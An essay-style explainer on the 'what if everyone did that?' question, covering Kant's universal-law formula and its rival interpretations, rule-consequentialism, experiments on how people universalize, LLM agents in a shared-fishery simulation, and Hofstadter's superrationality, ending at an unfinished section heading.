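# The universalizability test: asking "what if everyone did that?"

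## Kant's test: could everyone act on your principle?

The universalizability test is a way to judge an act by imagining that everyone adopted the principle behind it. People apply a rough version when they ask "what if everyone did that?", and philosophers have argued over more careful versions since Immanuel Kant made one the center of his ethics in 1785. Part of the difficulty is that the everyday question can mean three different things.

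A passenger rides a tram without a ticket. The tram would have run anyway, his seat would have stayed empty, and the operator will never notice one missing fare. A friend asks him what would happen if everyone did that. She may be asking Kant's question, which is whether his principle could be a law for everyone. He wants a free ride on a line that other people's fares keep open, and it is doubtful whether he can want that and also want free riding to be the rule for all. Or she may be thinking of the results. If nobody paid, the line would close, and perhaps one should not follow a rule that would do such damage if people generally followed it. Or she may be talking about what other people will actually do. Thousands of passengers face the same choice with the same reasons, and if he talks himself out of paying, many of them are probably doing the same this morning.

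The result of everyone doing something can differ from what one person's act causes, and from what that act shows about how others will behave. If everyone became a dentist, everyone would starve, but a student who enrolls in dental school doesn't cause mass starvation, and her choice gives her no reason to expect it.

### Kant's procedure

Kant set out his version in the *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, which most English-speaking philosophers now call the *Groundwork*. He was looking for a categorical imperative, a command of reason that binds people whatever they want, unlike advice on how to get rich or stay healthy. He concluded that there is only one, which is to act only on a maxim that you can "at the same time" will to become a universal law.

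A maxim is the principle a person acts on. A full statement of one names an act, the circumstances and a purpose, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* puts in the form "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E." To test a maxim, you suppose that it holds as a universal law, so that everyone in those circumstances acts on it and everyone knows this. Then you ask whether you could will that world while also willing to act on the maxim yourself. A person who wills an end, rather than just wishing for it, commits himself to bringing it about and so, if he is rational, to taking whatever necessary means are in his power. Kant is asking what you can consistently will, and does not suppose that your lie will make anyone else lie.

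Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money. He knows that he can never repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay it. His maxim is to borrow whenever he thinks himself in need and to promise repayment, knowing it will never come. If it were a universal law that everyone in need does this, lenders would know that such promises were worthless, and Kant expects that they would laugh at them. Nobody could then make such a promise or use one to get a loan. The maxim therefore cannot even be thought of as a universal law without contradiction, which commentators call a contradiction in conception. Pauline Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, points out that promising would become impossible immediately, rather than through a slow decline of trust, because one cannot make a real promise when both parties know that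 nobody will keep it.

Another of Kant's characters is prosperous, sees people around him in great hardship, and thinks, "What concern is it of mine?" He will take nothing from anybody and give nothing either. Kant grants that this maxim could be a law for everyone. The human race "might very well subsist" under it, perhaps better than in a world where people talk warmly of sympathy and then cheat each other. But Kant argues that a rational agent could not will it to be a law for everyone, because he may someday need other people's help and would have cut himself off from it by his own law. This conflict is called a contradiction in the will.

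Kant ties the strictness of a duty to the way a principle fails the test. If the principle leads to a contradiction in conception, the duty not to act on it is strict and allows no exceptions for inclination. The duties not to make lying promises and not to commit suicide to escape a miserable life are of this kind. A contradiction in the will indicates a looser duty, such as developing one's talents or giving others some help, where people can choose whom to help and how much.

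### Bad results and the golden rule

John Stuart Mill objected that these arguments never establish a contradiction and show only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone adopting the principle. Christine Korsgaard (1985) quotes and answers this objection in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*.

Kant had tried to answer this objection in advance. Early in the book, he separates the question of whether a false promise is prudent from the question of whether it is right. He writes that one must reject the maxim "not because of a disadvantage" to oneself or even to others, but because it has no place in a possible system of laws for everyone. The promise example supports him, since it doesn't depend on a world without promises being a bad one. Hegel objected, about a similar example of money left on deposit, that a world without deposits contains no contradiction. He was right, but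 the borrower's contradiction comes from imagining a world without promises while planning to use a promise to get his money.

The argument about helping is shakier, because it does mention something the man would dislike. Someone rich enough might accept the risk of going without help. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, answers that the argument doesn't depend on the man's dislikes. A finite rational being wills the means to its ends and cannot foresee all its future ends, so it wills in general that the means be available, including other people's help. Willing a law under which help never comes contradicts that. In 2017 Kleingeld thought that Kant's argument might not rule out the principle of someone who refuses both to give help and to accept it. By 2023 she had concluded that it does, because he sets himself ends while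 rejecting means that they may require. It is still open to doubt whether rationality commits a very secure person to so much.

The helping example also sounds like the golden rule, but Kant distinguished the two. In a footnote he finds the negative version, which forbids treating others in ways you would not want to be treated, inadequate. It yields no duties to oneself, and it excuses a man who would gladly go without help if he never had to give any. A criminal could also use it to argue that the judge should not sentence him, since the judge would not want to be sentenced either. According to Kleingeld, the underlying difference is that the golden rule measures actions against the preferences of whoever applies it, so a masochist or a misanthrope may reach an unusual answer. Kant's test applies to maxims and is supposed to give the same answer whoever uses it.

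### What contradicts what

Kant never made it clear enough where the contradiction lies. Korsgaard sorted the existing interpretations into three groups, and Kleingeld later proposed another interpretation. All of these interpretations condemn the lying promise, but for different reasons.

On the logical reading, the imagined world is inconceivable because it contradicts itself. Everyone there who is short of money makes false promises of repayment, yet promises of repayment don't exist there because nobody accepts them. This reading fits much of Kant's language, but it works only because promising is a practice, something that exists because people follow its rules. Killing doesn't depend on a practice and remains possible however many people kill, so a maxim of killing can never fail in this way.

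On the teleological reading, Kant imagines a purposive nature, in which every instinct and type of action has a purpose it is best fitted to serve. The purpose of promising is to create trust and so make cooperation possible, and universal false promising would make it unfit for that purpose. This reading suits Kant's argument about suicide, where he objects that self-love, whose function is to further life, would be destroying it. But the borrower can answer that he only wants cash and never committed himself to nature's purposes.

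Korsgaard herself thinks the contradiction is practical, meaning that the universal law would defeat the purpose in the borrower's maxim. He intends to raise money by a false promise. If false promising were the standard way for needy people to raise money, it would raise none, so in willing the law he wills the frustration of his own end. This shows what is unfair about his lie, which works only because other people are honest. Korsgaard's reading also answers F. H. Bradley's counterexample that "succor the poor" seems to destroy itself, since if everyone did it there would be no poor left to succor. A world without poverty would not frustrate the giver's purpose, which is to relieve poverty. Korsgaard explains contradictions in the will the same way, except that the law would thwart a purpose that any will must have, such as being effective in pursuing its ends.

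Kleingeld objects that a thwarted purpose is not what people ordinarily mean by a contradiction, and that Kant writes of a maxim or a will contradicting itself. The alternative is to take Kant's phrase "at the same time" literally and look for a contradiction between two acts of will. Someone who wills to eat chocolate and also wills that nobody, including himself, eat chocolate has a will that contradicts itself in this way. Similarly, the borrower wills to get money by a false promise, but in willing his maxim as a universal law he wills a world in which nobody, including him, gets money that way. This matches Kant's account of wrongdoing, in which we want the opposite of our maxim to remain the law but allow ourselves an exception, "just for this time only".

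Korsgaard's and Kleingeld's views may be closer than they look. Walschots (2023), in *The Volition Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, argues that Kleingeld needs at least one essential purpose of the will, happiness, to deal with the man who refuses to help. Kleingeld's reply includes something similar, though she treats willing the means as part of willing any end, not as a further purpose.

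### Who gets to word the maxim?

All of these readings take the maxim as given, and a familiar objection to Kant is that the person applying the test chooses how to word it. In *You Kant Dismiss Universalizability*, a 2014 post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of Levi, a left-wing restaurant owner who fires his head waiter, Riley, after finding out that Riley is a right-winger and a homophobe. Candice, a Kantian, protests that if this became the general rule, everyone would have half as many jobs to choose from. Levi replies that she has his maxim wrong. Alexander counts six candidates: Levi might be firing people he disagrees with politically, people on the right, people who discriminate against minorities, homophobes, people who are mean and hateful, or people whose views are so far beyond the pale that no rational defense of them is possible. Levi's friends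 would lose their jobs too if everyone fired people they disagreed with, but nobody he agrees with would suffer if the rule were to fire homophobes.

Candice's complaint is about bad results, and Alexander admits that this is not strictly Kantian. But Kant's version has the same difficulty, because the same dismissal passes or fails depending on how the principle is worded. Someone who may one day need a job from an employer of the other political party can hardly will that employers fire whomever they disagree with, but he can will that they fire homophobes without that conflict.

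The natural Kantian answer is that Levi can't choose how to word his maxim. Kant defines a maxim as "the principle on which the subject acts", so the right wording is the one that matches Levi's actual reasoning. If he would have fired a conservative waiter who had no quarrel with gay people, and kept a left-wing one who did, then "fire homophobes" is not his real maxim. The same answer rules out adding irrelevant details to a maxim. A borrower might narrow his to lying to this particular lender on a wet Tuesday, but the day was not among his reasons for lying. Even if it had been, narrowing the maxim would not help him, because if it were a universal law, the lender would know it and be on his guard on wet Tuesdays.

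Kant himself concedes that even the strictest self-examination never gets us "completely behind the secret springs of action", which limits this answer. Levi may not know his own maxim, and Candice certainly doesn't. A more awkward problem is that insisting on the real maxim catches only hypocrites, and Levi may be sincere. Suppose he really does act on the principle of firing people who discriminate against minorities, while a conservative owner, just as sincere, fires people who want to undermine traditional institutions. Each can will his own maxim as a law, and the job market still splits in two.

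To deal with the zealot, Alexander proposes universalizing both the maxim and the process you used to pick it. In his first, crude example, Scott lies and steals on the principle that everyone should do whatever gets Scott the most money, and he would be delighted to see that become a law. But Scott's process was to write his own name into the rule. If Paula does the same, her rule is to enrich Paula, and once everyone uses this process, they all rob one another. Levi's process was to pick a political value that matters to him and that excludes many potential employees. If conservatives do the same, everyone again has half as many jobs available to them.

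This is an improvement, since it focuses on what Levi and his counterpart have in common. But the problem remains, because a process also has to be described. Levi can describe his as finding out which views are in fact hateful and acting on the answer, and say that conservative owners who get a different answer have failed to follow it.

Alexander's own worry is that the test may not restrain the powerful. A tycoon who declares that no one should bother helping the needy has something to lose, though perhaps not much, if everyone starts tailoring maxims to their own advantage. But a tyrant whose maxim is that everyone obey him or die has nothing to lose. When Candice warns him that other people will now invent self-serving maxims too, he kills her. Alexander responds by borrowing the veil of ignorance from the political philosopher John Rawls, so that people choose the rules without knowing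 who they will turn out to be. This solves the problem, but it means moving to a different theory.

Kleingeld's version of the test is more Kantian than Alexander's, and it rules out the tyrant's maxim. The tyrant passes Alexander's version because it asks what would happen to him if other people reasoned as he does while he kept all his power. On Kleingeld's version he does not keep it. Kleingeld insists that in the world of the universalized maxim, other people actually succeed in subordinating your interests to theirs, rather than merely trying to. A tyrant who gives his own interests limitless priority would therefore have to will a world in which his interests come last, which he cannot do. This argument depends on writing his maxim with "I" rather than "the tyrant", but a Kantian can fairly insist that a law for every rational being should not refer to a particular person.

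### A harmless maxim and a murderous one

Wording also matters when the test seems to give a clearly wrong answer. The plan "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th" is harmless, but if everyone acted on it, there would be a bank run and most savers would get nothing. The plan therefore appears to defeat itself, much as the lying promise does. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015), which uses this example, deals with such cases by reformulating the maxim, such as by adding conditions. A saver might plan to withdraw her money that day if the bank can pay everyone who asks, and otherwise to come back later. Everyone could act on that plan, and it is probably what she meant in the first place.

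This looks suspiciously like what Levi did. According to the paper, the added clauses do not let bad maxims through elsewhere, and the lying promise is a fair test of that claim. Suppose the borrower resolves to promise falsely as long as lenders still believe such promises. If everyone were known to follow that rule, lenders would have good reason to stop believing the promises, and he would get no money. Under her amended rule, the saver would still get her money, but a few days late.

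Killing is harder for the test to rule out. Korsgaard can handle a man who murders his rival for a job, because wanting the job includes wanting to be secure in it, and if murder were the standard way to get jobs, the next applicant would murder him. But a man who kills out of hatred wants only his enemy dead, and he can have that however many other people do the same. Korsgaard admits that her test has difficulty with this case. She thinks Kant's theory is least helpful when the purpose is itself diseased or when somebody else has already brought evil into the situation, as when Kant notoriously refuses to allow a lie to a murderer at the door. Kleingeld adds the case of a surgeon who secretly kills a passer-by and uses the organs to save several patients. Universal adoption of the surgeon's principle would serve the purpose of saving patients rather than thwart it. For killing out of hatred,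 Korsgaard turns to another of Kant's formulas, the command to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. That formula plainly condemns the surgeon too.

Kleingeld thinks the universal-law formula can show on its own that killing is wrong. Someone who wills a law of killing out of hatred wills that others kill him if they come to hate him. But like any rational being, he also wills the means to his own future ends, and he must be alive to pursue them. The maxim is still conceivable as a law, so this is only a contradiction in the will, which Kant linked to the looser duties. In *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, Kleingeld (2018) addresses this difficulty in the case of killing for convenience and rejects the inference that such a duty must sometimes allow exceptions. Her answer still depends on the claim that every rational agent wills the means to his future ends, so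 it doesn't apply to a killer who no longer cares whether he lives, unless his indifference is itself irrational.

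## What would happen if everyone did it: rules and their consequences

Most people who ask "what if everyone did that?" mean that the results would be bad, not that anyone's will would contain a contradiction. The philosopher Marcus Singer made this argument explicit in 1955: if everyone's doing something would have disastrous or undesirable consequences, then "no one ought to do that" (quoted in Greene and Levinstein, *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*). Singer thought people were relying on this argument when they said things like "If everyone refused to serve, we would lose the war".

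Taken literally, the test would rule out harmless acts. It would be wrong to become a dentist, because if everyone did, there would be no one to grow food, and wrong to sit in a canoe, because the canoe would sink if everyone sat in it. The philosopher Brad Hooker, who uses the canoe example, suggests asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the thing. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, but few people want to, so there is still plenty of food.

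This repair makes the answer depend on what people happen to want. Greene and Levinstein give the example of hunting. If everyone feels free to hunt, the damage depends on how many people live nearby and how many of them enjoy hunting. Both numbers can change within a generation, which is awkward for a moral rule that people learn as children and keep for life.

### Judging rules instead of acts

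Rule-consequentialism, the main attempt to build a whole moral theory on this idea, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Its rival, act-consequentialism, holds that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have done more good. The two disagree about, for example, whether to keep a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces the view back to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that we frame the rule for the good of mankind, but that our practice "must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

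Early rule consequentialists imagined everyone complying with a rule. Hooker, whose version is probably the most influential today, instead imagines that the "overwhelming majority" of each new generation has internalized a whole code of rules. He takes into account the burdens of getting people to internalize the code, gives some priority to the worst off, and breaks ties in favor of the code closest to conventional morality. Much of this detail is meant to answer objections.

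### Ten walkers or a thousand

One old objection is that asking carefully what would happen if everyone did something gives the same answers as asking what would happen if one person did it. David Lyons made the classic case for this in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965).

The test can give a different answer when an act is described more fully. Suppose a lawn can survive ten walkers a day but not a thousand, and one of a thousand students wants to cut across it to save a minute. If his act is described as "crossing the lawn," he seemingly shouldn't do it, because the grass would die if all thousand students crossed. But six people have crossed today, and the effect of his crossing depends on that number. A fuller description of his act is "crossing a lawn that fewer than ten people have crossed today." If everyone did that, at most ten people would cross each day and the grass would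 survive. So he may cross, which is what he would have concluded from the effects of his own footsteps.

Suppose he arrives in the evening, after a thousand people have already killed the grass. His act is now crossing a dead lawn, which everyone could do without further harm, so again he may cross. The answer changes only if his own steps would do damage. Once the description of his act includes everything that affects the results of a single crossing, imagining that everyone does the same does not change the answer.

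The same worry applies to rules, as Podgorski explains in *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (2018). If following a rule sometimes does less good than breaking it, a better rule would make exceptions for those cases. For example, "keep off the grass" is a worse rule than "keep off the grass unless crossing would do more good". As exceptions are added, the best rule eventually requires only what an act-consequentialist would do anyway.

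Podgorski thinks that this argument fails, partly because of a point he credits to Allan Gibbard and Donald Regan. Suppose that all thousand students walk across the lawn, each knowing that the others will. No student could save the grass by staying off, so each is doing the most good he can, given what the others do. Yet together they kill a lawn that they could have saved. A thousand people can therefore all follow act-consequentialism perfectly and still do worse than they would have done under a good rule. The argument also assumes that everyone follows the rule. When some people don't, the best act for one person may be to break the rule that would be best for everyone to follow.

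A more practical solution is to compare only rules that people could learn and use. Letting the first ten walkers each day take the shortcut is better in theory than a ban, but no walker knows how many have already taken it. Finding out would take longer than the shortcut saves, and people in a hurry will guess too low. For reasons like these, even act-consequentialists rarely recommend calculating the results of each act. They also worry that people would stop trusting one another if everyone broke promises whenever doing so seemed to have better results.

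Teaching a code also takes time and effort, which must be subtracted from the code's value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simple code is worth n once people accept it, and a more demanding code is worth n + 5. If teaching the simple code subtracts 1 and teaching the demanding one subtracts 7, the simple code is better overall, at n − 1 compared with n − 2. A code with an exception whenever breaking it would do some good would be very hard to teach, so the best teachable code will be fairly simple and will sometimes forbid a harmless shortcut. This answers Lyons, but only because of contingent facts about people. If we could learn any rule without effort and always knew the count, there would be much less to prevent the collapse.

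### Why should a false supposition matter?

The student at the edge of the lawn could reply more simply that not everyone is going to cross. Ewing considers this reply in *What Would Happen If Everybody Acted Like Me?* He asks how the bad results of everyone doing something can count against one person doing it, when it is certain that not everyone will. One of his examples is a man whose income tax matters a good deal to him but makes almost no difference to the state. Another is a man of military age whose enlistment won't shorten the war and may well kill him. If only the effects of the single act counted, the first man shouldn't pay and the second shouldn't enlist, yet hardly anyone would accept that. The danger of setting a bad example doesn't explain why, because the taxpayer could keep his evasion secret.

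Ewing answers by looking at the excuse. Almost every taxpayer could say that his share makes no difference. If this justified one person in not paying, it would justify nearly all of them. It can't be right that nearly nobody should pay taxes, so the excuse doesn't justify anyone. A taxpayer with ten children to support, or a voter with a temperature of 104, has an excuse that few others share, and it may be a good one. On this view, the supposition that everyone does it doesn't have to be true, since it is used to show that an excuse would justify too many people.

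It's a good answer, but Ewing sees that it leaves the utilitarian with two conflicting conclusions. The utilitarian now has an argument from his own premises that he ought to pay, but he still believes that whether an act is right depends on the consequences of that particular act, which implies that he needn't.

One way to resolve this is to say that not paying is wrong because it is unfair. Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, imagines dropping trash on a street that stays pleasant because the neighbors carry theirs home. The litterer depends on other people's restraint while exempting himself from it, and asking "what if everyone did that?" points this out. The complaint makes sense only if not everyone litters, because otherwise there would be no restraint to take advantage of. Salomon accepts that it doesn't apply to someone who drives a gas-guzzler to work in a place where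 nobody is trying to cut emissions, although there may be other objections to driving it.

Fairness also helps to explain why becoming a dentist is different from cutting across a lawn. Salomon discusses two characters invented by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky. Dalrymple wants to leave her farm and become a dentist, and when someone asks what would happen if nobody farmed, she can reasonably answer that not everyone will give up farming. Throckmorton wants to cut across a newly seeded lawn, and a similar answer sounds much worse from him. Brennan and Lomasky conclude that asking "what if everyone did that?" is only a rough guide to unfairness, and that the unfairness is what makes an act wrong.

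Salomon wants the question to do more than that, so he proposes describing the act in a way that would appeal to most of the people involved. Under that description, Dalrymple is pursuing the work she wants. If her neighbors like farming, they can all do the same without causing a famine. If they hate farming and want to leave too, she is making an exception of herself. These verdicts seem right, but Brennan and Lomasky have the stronger argument, because Salomon chooses the description by asking whether Dalrymple would be putting her own wishes above other people's, which is already a question about fairness.

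Greene and Levinstein reply differently, arguing that when people reason alike, their choices can depend on each other even if neither choice causes the other.

### Good rules in a world that breaks them

The ideal-world objection is more damaging. Derek Parfit's example is a rule never to use violence. If everyone followed it, the world would be peaceful, and it is hard to see how another rule could do better. In the actual world, people who followed it could not defend themselves or anyone else against a murderer.

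The obvious fix for strict pacifism is to allow violence in self-defense. But if everyone followed that rule, nobody would be violent first, so the results would be the same as under strict pacifism. The same is true of a rule to kill as many people as you can once somebody else has been violent. We can't choose between these rules by imagining that everyone follows them, because they differ only in what people should do when someone breaks them.

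Hooker's solution is to evaluate codes at 90% acceptance. If a tenth of the population hasn't accepted the code, rules about resisting and punishing aggressors are worth teaching, whereas at 100% teaching them would take effort and bring no benefit. Michael Ridge complained that the figure seemed to be "pulled out of thin air", and Hooker has admitted to worrying about what counts as an overwhelming majority. Hooker and Fletcher, in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, explain that the level should be far enough below 100% to bring out the complications of partial compliance. That is a reason to choose a figure below 100%, but not 90% in particular.

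Ridge prefers to work out how well each moral code would do at every level of acceptance and pick the one with the best average. This avoids having to choose a single level, though Holly Smith has asked why levels that will never occur should count. Pacifism fails under both Ridge's method and one that uses a single level, because it does badly when even a small minority is violent.

Podgorski argues that Hooker and Ridge have misdiagnosed the problem. His counterexample uses a pointless rule, to do a jumping jack at noon every day. Suppose one device will shower the world with good things forever if more than 80% of people accept this rule. A second device will destroy the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while acceptance is at its actual level, which is lower. On Hooker's theory, this is the rule to follow because it has wonderful results at 90% acceptance. It also wins on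 Ridge's theory, because the enormous benefits at all the levels above 80% outweigh the loss at the actual one. On both theories, you should therefore do the jumping jack, even though it will destroy the universe.

Hooker's code would include a rule about preventing disasters, but Podgorski can stipulate that the first device responds only if people accept the jumping-jack rule without exceptions. The devices are deliberately silly, but the problem doesn't depend on them. Salomon imagines a world where poverty would end if 90% of well-off people gave to charity. Far fewer do, and the people running the underfunded charities are so resentful that they do more harm than good with whatever they receive. Giving them money would be a mistake, but a theory that evaluates rules at 90% acceptance would require it.

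A rule-consequentialist might try to give decisive weight to what happens when you follow the rule here and now. If he evaluates codes by the effects of complying with them, his theory again collapses into act-consequentialism. Whenever a code tells you to do less than the most good in your exact circumstances, adding an exception for those circumstances produces a code that does better there and the same everywhere else, so he has to prefer the new code. He can reply that nobody could teach a generation an exception that fits one person on one afternoon. That is true, but it means going back to evaluating codes by the effects of accepting them, and the jumping-jack case is still a problem for that approach.

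Podgorski argues more generally that the morality of our actions depends on what happens in this world, not in worlds we can't bring about. This seems right as an objection to any theory that makes "what if everyone did that?" the final test of right and wrong. Podgorski allows that imagined worlds can be relevant to judging an institution or a practice, as long as judging a practice good doesn't automatically permit individuals to follow it. Salomon treats the question as raising one kind of objection among many, so he can condemn littering and still permit self-defense.

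### How people use the question

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether people actually reason this way. They used threshold cases, such as the lawn, in which a few people doing something harms no one but many doing it harms everyone. These cases are useful because a single act does no harm and may break no existing rule, so someone who objects to it probably has another reason.

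U(n) is total welfare when n people do the thing. The researchers predicted that people would compare U(0), where nobody does it, with U(nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number who would do it if they felt free to. This comparison is the repaired version of the dentist argument. In their model, the probability that someone finds the act acceptable is 1/(1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β)), where τ is how strongly the welfare difference affects the judgment and β is a general leaning toward approval or disapproval.

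In the main story, twenty vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version the others aren't interested in it, and in the other all nineteen would like to use it but hold back because they worry about the fish. John's using the hook is harmless in both, but 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first version and only 44% in the second (n = 608).

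Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that the community disapproved of the hook. So in a second experiment, the others always wanted the hook but refrained out of a personal commitment to traditional fishing, without knowing of any danger to the fish. When no number of hooks could hurt the fish, 93% said that John could use one. When more than five hooks would wipe out the fish, 51% said he could (n = 250). This result is slightly awkward for the fairness account because the others weren't holding back to protect the fish, although John still benefits from their restraint.

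In another story, John operates a tour boat. A new motor oil would increase his profits, but the fish would die if too many people used it. John doesn't need the fish, so his plan would work even if everyone used the oil. Participants' approval of his using it still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen wanted to use it too. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, John's plan would fail the test only if it would defeat itself when everyone adopted it, but participants were also thinking about everyone's welfare. Her reading may be right about Kant, but it doesn't describe how these people were using the question.

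Only a minority answered as the model predicts. When Levine and colleagues asked each participant about several different numbers of interested people, 55% always approved of John using the hook and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers depending on the number, mostly around the point where the fish would start to die. When the researchers moved that threshold, the point where answers changed moved too. The study excluded half of its 700 recruits for failing control questions, so the 27% is a share of the more careful readers. People accept the argument more readily when someone offers it to them. In a separate study, in 77% of responses to threshold cases, participants rated "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a convincing explanation of why the act was wrong.

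The researchers also told stories to children aged 4 to 11. In one, Jimmy wants to take a rock from a stone path for his collection. Either nobody else wants one, or all the other children do but have decided to leave the path intact. When judging the first story they heard, children were more likely to say taking the rock was okay if Jimmy was the only one interested (n = 185). But of the 180 who judged both kinds of story, 79% gave the same answer both times, 14% switched in the predicted direction and 6% switched the other way. MIT News' *How we make moral decisions* gives the impression that most of the children drew the distinction, but only about one in seven did.

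### Language models sharing a fishery

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had groups of language-model agents share a resource, such as a stock of fish, and decide each month how much to take. Many groups quickly used it up. The researchers suspected that the agents weren't thinking through what would happen if everyone was greedy, so they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a specified amount, "the shared resources will decrease next month". With this addition, the agents did significantly better at sustaining the resource.

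This is weak evidence that moral reasoning helped, because the added sentence gives the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to work out. Even a completely selfish agent could use that information to make sure it had fish to catch next month.

The benefit also depended on the model. In the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for all twelve months without the prompt by taking less than half the fish at the start. GPT-4o-mini and the Llama models failed without it. Groups that failed typically took more than 70% of the fish in the first harvest, and their fisheries collapsed within a month or two. The prompt made no difference to the Llama-2 models or to Qwen-2.5-7B. All of these models are now well behind the best ones.

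Some later work looks at institutions instead of moral prompts. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses the same simulated commons to study self-governance. Other researchers have studied how elected leaders, sanctions and reputation affect cooperation among AI agents.

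## When other people's choices match yours: superrationality and policy-level reasoning

If many of the other passengers are reasoning like the one riding the tram without a ticket, he can be less certain that they will all keep paying regardless of what he does.

Arguments about this usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes a version played for cash. Two players who can't communicate each send in a choice to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $3 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If they choose differently, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player $2 more if the other cooperates and $1 more if the other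 defects. Both players can work this out, so both defect and get $1 each instead of $3.

### One answer for everyone

Hofstadter thinks this reasoning goes wrong by treating the other player's choice as unconnected with one's own. He considers twenty players, each of whom makes a single choice that applies against all nineteen others. He assumes that if there is a rational choice, it is the same for everyone, because an argument that compels one rational person must compel the rest. He also assumes that all twenty are rational, face the same payoffs and know this about one another. They will therefore all make the same choice, which leaves only two possible outcomes. Each player gets $57 (nineteen times $3) if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects. Each would rather have $57, so each cooperates. Hofstadter calls this superrationality, which means reasoning on the expectation that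 equally rational players in the same position will reach the same answer.

People who reach the same answer may still act differently. Hofstadter imagines a trillionaire who offers twenty people a billion dollars, which goes to whoever sends a telegram asking for it, provided that nobody else does. Nobody wins if all twenty send one or if none of them do. Superrational players would each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen number came up. Exactly one telegram would then arrive about 38% of the time, giving each player a chance of nearly 2%. The same approach works for the dentist example, since everyone could adopt a procedure that sends only some people to dental school. Dice don't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because if both players cooperate with probability r, each expects 1 + 3r − r² dollars, which is highest when r is 1.

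### Fourteen defectors

In 1983 Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, with *Scientific American* paying the winnings. He told them to get as much as they could for themselves, and he expected a majority to cooperate. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each.

Hardly anyone used Hofstadter's argument. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice, then defected because nothing he did would affect anybody else. The philosopher Dan Dennett cooperated because he would rather be swindled into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than swindle someone else. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin. Martin Gardner associated cooperating with Kant's imperative but defected with a sigh. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's thinking. He assumed that other people's minds worked like his, noticed that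 he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and accurately estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. But he then treated that number as fixed and calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting.

The trial is a weak test of superrationality, because Hofstadter's letter told the players that they were all about equally bright, but not that everyone would be choosing by reason alone. He later wished it had. The payoffs do show how badly cooperators do when other people aren't reasoning the same way.

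The argument can hold even if you aren't certain that the other player will choose as you do. Suppose he makes the same choice as you with probability p, whichever choice you make. Cooperating is worth 3p, since you get $3 if he matches you and nothing if he doesn't. Defecting is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5, or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, which requires p to be more than 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold is the same against nineteen opponents as against one.

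Among Hofstadter's friends, two players picked at random made the same choice only 56% of the time. Even a much higher rate might not justify cooperating, because your choice also has to be evidence of theirs. Suppose 90% of people cooperate regardless of how you reason. If you cooperated, most others would match you, but you would earn an average of only $2.70 per opponent, compared with $4.60 for defecting.

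Thinking alike can also make things worse. In a game invented by the logician Bob Wolf, a friend of Hofstadter's, twenty people sit in separate cubicles with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. Those who don't push get $1,000 each if nobody pushes, and otherwise nothing. Not pushing seems the obvious choice to Hofstadter, but he sees how players could end up pushing. A player who wavers slightly will realize that the others are probably wavering too, which gives him a better reason to waver. Once each of the other nineteen has more than about an 11% chance of pushing, pushing pays more on average. Hofstadter suspects that clever players would reach that point faster than slow ones.

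### Good news about a twin

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls Hofstadter's kind of argument the "fallacy of the twins". He objects, as Nagel did, that even if two players are certain to choose alike, neither choice causes the other. A player who cooperates learns that his twin will cooperate too, but he gives up a dollar or two and does nothing to make the twin cooperate.

Hofstadter answers with the example of two pupils in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, and nobody thinks one influenced the other. If one pupil is about to hand in 49, checks her work and changes it to 39, she also changes her mind about what the other pupil wrote, without thinking that her correction changed his paper. In the same way, a player who discovers that cooperating is rational learns something about what the other players chose, even if they sealed their envelopes a week ago.

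This answers the charge of magical thinking, but it doesn't establish that anyone should cooperate. The pupil works out the answer first and then infers what the other pupil wrote. She can't settle on 49 because she would be happier if everyone had written 49. Hofstadter's player does something similar when he asks which answer he would like everyone to have reached. Someone who favors defecting can accept that all rational players choose alike and conclude that they all defect. Hofstadter writes that his self-reinforcing logic "holds whether you play C or D". He still needs a reason to evaluate a choice as if it settled every choice that comes out of the same reasoning. According to an entry on the online forum LessWrong, he never published a full theory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the same intuition into one.

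### Choosing what a procedure will do

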